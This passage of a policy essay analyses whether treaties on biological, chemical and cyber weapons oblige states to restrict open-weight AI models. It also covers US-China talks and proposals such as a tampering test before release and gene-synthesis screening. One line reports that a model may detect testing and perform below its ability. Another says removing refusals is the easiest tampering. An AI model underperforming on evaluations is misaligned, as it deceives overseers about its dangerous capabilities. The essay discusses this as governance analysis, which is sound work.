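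If a duty to prevent does apply, the 2007 judgment is the best guide to what it involves. The court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although Serbia had neither committed it nor been complicit in it. It held that a state must use the means reasonably available to it once it learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The court expressly declined to set a standard for every treaty that contains a duty to prevent, so the ruling applies to weapons treaties only by analogy.

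Serbia knew which forces were dangerous and had close ties to them. The government in this example has no influence over the attacker but plenty over the company. It cannot know who will misuse the model, but it could know that the model gives novices substantial help with pathogens if someone has tested for that. Requiring knowledge of a particular attacker would in effect remove the duty, because nobody can withdraw the weights by the time that attacker is identified. But if knowledge of a general risk is enough, states could be in breach over many other technologies that a few people abuse.

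Legal scholars have had a similar argument about hacking. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) concludes that a state must act against seriously harmful cyber operations from its territory when it knows of them, but largely rejects a general duty to take precautions against operations that nobody has yet planned. In *'Cyber Due Diligence'* (2021), Antonio Coco and Talita Dias argue that states already have a patchwork of duties that can require them to prevent harm as well as stop it. Their approach would make it easier to hold a state responsible for a reckless release, but neither work settles how the weapons treaties apply to a published model.

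A standard based on knowledge can also discourage testing. The more a government learns by testing models for dangerous abilities, the harder it becomes to excuse doing nothing, so a government that wanted to avoid responsibility might prefer not to test. The words "should normally have learned" limit this tactic, but the temptation will remain until testing before release is normal practice everywhere.

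The government could raise two further defences. The first is that the attacker would have used another country's model. The court rejected a similar argument in 2007, holding that a state can breach its duty even if its best efforts would have failed, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. But it awarded Bosnia no money for the failure to prevent, since nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the genocide. The second defence is that the attack failed. The court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. A weapons treaty may work differently, because it also forbids developing and possessing the weapon. But if the attacker never produced a pathogen, it is hard to say what the publishing state failed to prevent.

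Under current law, a claim against the publishing state would probably fail. It would be stronger if the government had the power to delay the release, held test results showing serious uplift in biology, and still did nothing. No authority has ruled on such a case, and there is still too little public evidence on uplift to make it easy to prove that a government knew of the risk.

### Why cyberattacks fall outside these treaties

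No treaty bans cyber weapons the way the two conventions ban biological and chemical weapons. A ban would be difficult to write, because defensive and offensive tools overlap and many governments want to keep their offensive ones. If the man in the example had used the model to attack a hospital's computers, none of the duties in the table would apply.

In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that general international law forbids a state from knowingly allowing its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states. This rule is of little use against open-weight models, because the attacker runs the copy outside the publishing state, so the attack does not come from that state's territory.

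UN members have also endorsed 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour online, which a group of government experts proposed in 2015. One repeats the rule about territory, but with "should" instead of "must". In 2021 another group of experts added that nobody expects a state to monitor everything that happens on its networks. Under the norm most relevant to the problem, states should seek to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. A government could use this norm to justify limits on a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, but other countries could not require it to impose them. Most models are also not malicious tools in any ordinary sense.

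The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, will bind its parties once 40 states have ratified it. It requires them to criminalise acts such as illegal access to computers and to help one another with electronic evidence. This helps police pursue attackers across borders, but the convention does not limit what governments may develop.

One of its offences is more relevant to models. States must criminalise supplying a program designed or adapted primarily for committing certain computer crimes, if the supplier intends that use. This clearly doesn't cover a developer that publishes a general-purpose model, but it might cover someone who retrains the model to break into computers and offers it to criminals. The offence could therefore apply to some of the people who alter models, whom the EU's rules for providers mostly don't cover, though prosecutors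 would have to identify them and prove their intent.

### Inspections for chemicals but not for biology

The two weapons conventions differ even more in enforcement than in wording. The CWC has a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with its own inspectors. States declare their relevant chemical plants. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that plants making listed chemicals or many other organic chemicals are open to OPCW inspection. A state can also request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another country, though none ever has.

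These inspections can find suspicious chemicals, but they were not designed to find a model on a private computer. They may also become less reliable as AI improves. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of OPCW scientific advisers, warns that language models and open-source tools for planning chemical synthesis could undermine the convention. Remotely operated automated laboratories may reduce the need for hands-on skill and change the signs that inspectors look for. The advisers want the OPCW to develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with states. They also recommend monitoring, outreach, training and help for countries with less expertise, all of which the OPCW can do without a new treaty.

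The BWC has no inspectors and no organisation like the one that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. A small support unit in Geneva administers the treaty, and states exchange yearly reports that nobody verifies. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council voted down its request for an investigation.

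In the 1990s, states began negotiating a legally binding protocol to fix this, which would have introduced declarations and visits to facilities. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats but would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection had some force, because a laboratory can use much the same equipment to grow a dangerous agent for a vaccine or a weapon. But without the protocol, biological weapons have had the weakest checks ever since, even though a successful biological attack could do the most harm.

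The United States returned to the subject in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Smith and colleagues describe such uses of AI as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. AI could help analysts spot inconsistencies in reports or satellite images, but it needs data. The OPCW's advisers can propose using AI to process declarations because states already have to declare chemical plants. Under the BWC, an AI system would have only the unverified yearly reports and public information. It would also be aimed mainly at state weapons programmes and would be unlikely to detect one person with a downloaded model.

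### The Geneva talks of 2026

States agreed in 2022 to put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group on strengthening the BWC. The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block the result. It failed to finish its report in December 2025, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records, and added a session in February 2026.

It came closer in August, and by the end of that session delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft, including almost all the text on what future verification talks should cover, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that agreement on each paragraph is provisional, and states don't have to keep to it if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections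 at recent sessions. The United States also questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, less than a year after Trump had promised to lead on enforcing the convention.

Even a successful report would not create inspections. The draft proposes another working group, open to all states, to discuss compliance and verification. It would also set up a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments, which could matter sooner for AI. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports progress on this mechanism, including annual reports to the member states. The chair of the existing working group opened its August session by pointing to the recent use of AI to design viruses not found in nature. A regular scientific review could give governments a shared account of what models can do and make it harder for any of them to claim ignorance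 later.

UNODA's meeting page listed the working group's last session for December 7 to 11, 2026, and the group's report is due at a review conference in 2027. The chair has warned that some decisions not made by then might have to wait for the following conference, in 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

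One of the hardest disputes in Geneva, now decades old, is over exports of equipment and materials that might contribute to weapons. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse these transfers, while importing countries object when refusals keep them from peaceful technology. A limit on publishing the weights of capable models would raise the same objection, probably from many of the same countries, and would affect far more people than a refused shipment of laboratory equipment.

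## Whether open release strengthens the case for new obligations on states

Existing treaties leave a government largely free to let a company publish a capable model, so anyone who wants states to prevent dangerous releases has to argue for new duties. The argument has four premises:

1. Published weights are available in every country at once.
2. No government can take them back.
3. A release that one state permits undoes the restraint of the others.
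4. Only a rule that binds every state with a capable developer closes that gap.

The first two are hard to dispute. In the Singapore statement of research aims, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after a release. National barriers do little to slow this spread. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models downloaded from the site come from Chinese companies, according to Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper in The Wire China (June 2026).

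The third premise extends the earlier calculation about ten developers to governments, since one permissive government is enough for a model to become public. But it holds only for abilities that the published model has. If American companies keep a stronger model closed, a weaker Chinese release does not make the stronger model's additional abilities public. The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because the word "only" rules out every less demanding arrangement.

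### Checking compliance by downloading the model

Loke and Casper think that open weights largely avoid the problem of secret cheating, which usually worries negotiators of weapons treaties. Researchers anywhere can download a published model, test it and compare the results with an agreed standard, whereas checking a closed model requires the developer's cooperation. For a simple ban on publishing, the argument is even stronger than they make it, because a state cannot permit a public release in secret.

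However, the evidence becomes available only after the release, when it is too late to stop the model from spreading, so such checks deter only governments that care about being caught.

A good test result also proves less than a bad one. If testers retrain a model and it becomes dangerous, they have shown a breach, but if they fail, a more skilled team may still succeed a year later. Bengio and colleagues add that a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

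A rule that requires testing before publication loses most of the advantage of public weights, because testers need access while the weights are still private. The British and American agencies could not run every test on Kimi K3 before its release. They could run the remaining tests once the weights were public, but by then anyone else could download the weights too.

### Whether two governments would be enough

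Very few countries have developers that can train a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. An agreement between the two, or similar laws in each, would cover most of today's leading developers. National law can also have an effect without a treaty. Ding and Anderson link the caution of Chinese developers to the draft export catalogue, and report that China's economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards.

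But a country's share of computing power better predicts who will develop a capability first than who will develop it eventually. Developers in Abu Dhabi and France already publish weights, and training a model to any fixed level tends to get cheaper. National laws are also easy to reverse. The United States, for example, rescinded its only rule on exporting weights without ever enforcing it. A government that had promised a rival it would keep such a rule would have to break that promise to rescind it. It would also lose less by restraining its own companies if it knew that the rival was restraining its companies too.

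The small number of capable developers is a good reason to start with the United States and China instead of the whole UN. A binding agreement between those two states would still create new obligations, so the small number of developers is an argument against new obligations only if separate national laws would be enough.

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI risks since 2023, with modest results. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the American delegation raised the danger of runaway AI. The Chinese delegation dismissed this as academic and turned the discussion to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Even so, the two governments agreed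 that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* (2026) reports that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would draw up a protocol to keep non-state actors from taking advantage of AI models. It is hard to see how any protocol could achieve that while companies in both countries publish their models' weights.

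At the September summit, the two governments made a narrower agreement to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects an AI agent breaking into websites to be one trigger. Such a channel suits accidents that a company can see on its own systems, but no company has anything to report when a stranger misuses a downloaded model.

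Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That could be a first step towards a shared test. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. None of the reported outcomes limits which weights a company may publish.

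### Attackers and models beyond a treaty's reach

A treaty binds governments, so it cannot stop a private attacker from using a model that is already on his computer. Its supporters can reply that it would cut the supply of newer models, but how much that helps depends on whom it delays.

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) gives each group of users a rate, λ, at which its members find an adequate substitute for a withheld model. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that someone still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). An open release helps only people still waiting, so this chance also measures how much the release adds for the group.

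The paper's baseline settings, which are assumed rather than measured, have sophisticated attackers getting a comparable model another way at a rate of 0.95 per year, an average wait of 1.05 years. The rate for defenders is 0.70, an average wait of 1.43 years. After one year, a release would still add 39 percent of the model's full benefit for these attackers and 50 percent for defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get a comparable model, would gain nearly all of the benefit.

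Each rate is the sum of separate routes, such as theft, paid access through intermediaries and releases by foreign companies. A treaty on open release would close only the last route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign releases account for 0.50 of the sophisticated attackers' rate and 0.60 of the defenders'. Without those releases, the average wait rises from 1.05 to 2.2 years for the attackers and from 1.43 to 10 years for the defenders. Unless closed developers gave them access, defenders such as the people who maintain a hospital's software would lose much more than a state's hackers.

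Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions, so the paper does not conclude that open release is better. Commey's model helps show where a treaty would do the most good. In biology, opportunistic attackers are a large part of the concern and defenders can do less with the same AI model, so delay is more valuable. In hacking, many defenders need the AI model quickly, and a treaty could easily do more harm than good.

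A treaty can restrict access only to the abilities that newer models would add to those of models already public. Each capable model released before the treaty therefore reduces its value.

### Rules that protect an industry

A safety rule can also be used to hold back a competitor. Loke and Casper support cooperation on open weights, but they warn that both governments may be tempted to use safety standards against each other. Each already has reason to suspect the other. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The department cited data security and supply chain risks, which are reasonable concerns for government computers. But the order doesn't stop an attacker from using a copy of DeepSeek,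 and Chinese companies can read it as help for their American competitors. American companies can likewise read China's draft catalogue, which also covers solar panels, as help for their Chinese competitors.

Countries without leading developers have more to lose from a limit on open release than the United States or China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, a government-funded Japanese model, builds on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. *The Open-Weight Paradox* counts only 30 countries whose public cloud services offer the processors that advanced AI needs. Much of the world would see a limit agreed between Washington and Beijing as two rich countries deciding what everyone else may use.

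China has already created an institution relevant to this complaint, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based intergovernmental body. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. The agreement commits WAICO to promoting global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but the published summaries mention no power to test models or restrict their release. Xi described the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

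Homeland Security News Wire describes WAICO mainly as a way to spread Chinese open models abroad, and notes that an institution that can distribute a resource can also restrict access to it. If that is right, WAICO would be a poor place to negotiate limits on open release, because China, its host, gains influence from the releases. But an agreement that ignored WAICO's members would have little support among the countries that rely on these models.

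Good design could reduce the risk of protectionism but not remove it. Negotiators could tie the rule to dangerous abilities instead of size or market rank, apply the same test to every developer, and publish enough of the method for outsiders to repeat the test after release. They could also offer something in return, as the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did when it promised access to peaceful nuclear technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. For AI, that might mean cheap access to closed models. Countries that accepted would still depend on a foreign company that could cut them off, and avoiding that dependence is one advantage of open weights.

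### Whether diplomats can keep up

Open models reach the hacking ability of closed ones in about four to seven months, while treaty talks usually take years. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without human control, ended without a commitment to binding rules. According to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, governments agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had proposed negotiating actual rules, and the UN secretary-general had wanted those negotiations to begin in 2026. The AI researcher Max Tegmark complained that states were settling for talk for the 14th year.

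A two-year extension alone is at least three times as long as open models take to catch up. By the time a treaty on open release took effect, it would probably apply to models very different from those its negotiators had in mind.

The comparison with autonomous weapons is somewhat unfair to a treaty on weights. Any of the 128 parties to the convention that covers autonomous weapons can block a decision, and leading military powers want the weapons it might restrict, whereas no government wants a terrorist to have a pandemic virus. States have also moved faster in other settings. The United States proposed what became Resolution 1540 in September 2003, and the Security Council adopted it the following April. WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, as Gokce reported in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026).

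These quick agreements left the difficult details for later or for each state to decide. To limit open release, negotiators would have to settle what level of ability is too dangerous and who measures it. They could still save time by agreeing on the procedure and letting a technical body update the levels. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, which its members used in 2019 to add new nerve agents.

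### A tampering test before release

A specific duty makes the difficulties clearer. Suppose states agreed not to permit the open release of any model above a set capability level without an independent tampering test.

As worded, this duty requires only that a model be tested, so it would also have to oblige the state to refuse a release if tampering made the model too dangerous. It also needs two thresholds. If the only threshold were based on dangerous ability with refusals removed, every model above it would automatically fail the test, because removing refusals is the easiest form of tampering. The first threshold should therefore be based on general ability and determine which models need testing. The second should be based on how much dangerous help testers can get from the model when they have an agreed budget for retraining it.

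Negotiators would struggle to agree on where to set the second level. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a paper on American policy towards open weights and biological risk, cites an Anthropic trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons by a factor of 2.53. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found no benefit in its main outcome. Governments that wanted a strict limit would cite the Anthropic trial, while those with models to publish would cite Hong and colleagues' trial.

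The test would also make mistakes. Suppose two of the models submitted each year are dangerous and the test has a 90 percent chance of detecting each one. The chance that at least one gets through is 19 percent (1 − 0.9²) in the first year and 47 percent (1 − 0.9⁶) over three years.

The duty works best when the developer is Chinese. Beijing can stop a release, and the filing in its draft catalogue would give officials a natural point to ask for test results. China would probably insist on a Chinese tester, but foreign researchers could repeat the test once the weights were public, and a tester that kept approving dangerous models would soon lose credibility.

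The technical side is just as manageable for an American developer. OpenAI has already done such testing on gpt-oss, though the duty would require an independent tester. The obstacles are legal. Congress would have to pass a law allowing the government to block publication, and courts might treat blocking a release as a restriction on speech. A formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

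A developer in a state outside the agreement could publish whatever it liked. Member states could deny the developer chips and rented computing, which would matter a great deal for a very large model but much less for a smaller one. If the developer published anyway, developers inside the agreement would ask why they should still hold back.

Stolen weights fall outside the duty because no state permitted their release. Covering them would require a separate duty on states to make developers protect their weights. The test might even make theft more attractive, since the most dangerous models would no longer be available legally. A government could also leak a model and blame a thief, and so break the ban in secret after all.

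States cannot recall a model that is already public, whatever their obligations. A new obligation could cover altered versions, requiring a state to act when someone retrains an old model on dangerous material and shares the result. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by 2025, and nobody could test them all. Blocking the release of a new model also achieves little if a dangerous model that is at least as capable is already public.

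A small model might reach the level later in two ways. Developers may learn to train small models as capable as today's large ones. A level based on ability would cover these models, but one based on size or training computation would miss them. Alternatively, a developer may publish a model that is safely below the level, and other people may then improve it with more training or better software, which the earlier test would not have measured. Testers could allow a margin for later improvement, but a wide margin would block many harmless models.

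### Controls on materials and gene synthesis

States could instead accept a duty to control the materials for biological weapons, mainly by requiring gene-synthesis screening. This would help in all six cases because it does not depend on where the attacker's model came from.

A missed order would also do less harm than a failed release test. When a supplier misses a suspicious order, one customer gets through once, and the supplier still checks the next order. Suppose an attacker needs three orders and each has a nine in ten chance of being stopped. If the checks are independent, all three get through about one time in 1,000. Splitting orders among suppliers would improve the attacker's odds, but repeated checks are still an advantage, and no rule on publishing weights can provide them.

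The duty has its own gaps. A state with careless suppliers could weaken it, although customs officers can stop goods at the border, which they cannot do with a download. The duty would also miss someone who steals a pathogen from a laboratory, because they never place an order. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* also describes poor enforcement of controls within the United States. In January 2026 police and the FBI raided a house in Las Vegas and found laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquids. The house was linked to a person who had run an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, which the authorities had discovered three years earlier. They had known of a possible Las Vegas connection since 2023 but found the house only after a separate tip.

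This duty is probably easier to negotiate, because it builds on Resolution 1540 and requires no country to give up a leading export. In biology, open release strengthens the case for this duty more clearly than the case for a release test, because the duty works even if governments never manage to control the models. Of the two, only the release test would have any effect on hacking.

### Who would support new duties

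Beijing supports international cooperation in general terms. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. His government has been less clear about open weights. Homeland Security News Wire reports that China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and that its standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models. These steps are compatible with a duty to test, but they are domestic, and Beijing can change them at any time.

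The United States is the main obstacle to new obligations. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. His position may be more flexible, since Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report from the same day in which he said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead can help American defenders find flaws first, but it does not disable the attackers' copies of the models.

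The EU has concentrated on binding rules for its own market. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Mistral, the leading French developer of open models, has reportedly committed to the EU's code of practice. The EU also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in September 2024, which shows that it will accept treaty duties on AI. That convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, gives each party considerable freedom over how it treats private companies, and does not limit the publication of weights. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, went further than any of the three when he said at the Shenzhen summit that it was "past time" for international frameworks.

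Researchers disagree about where to start. Loke and Casper want a working group of American and Chinese specialists to share concerns and best practices, then develop standards for high-risk open models, and only later discuss red lines. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* instead considers measures the United States could take without China's agreement, most of them only if the government found the risk unacceptable.

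*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with controls built into the chips that run the models. Weights could then circulate freely, while the hardware limited what people could do with them. These controls could restrict copies that no release rule can recall, but not when those copies run on the many older chips that lack them. People would also have to accept official checks on their own computers.
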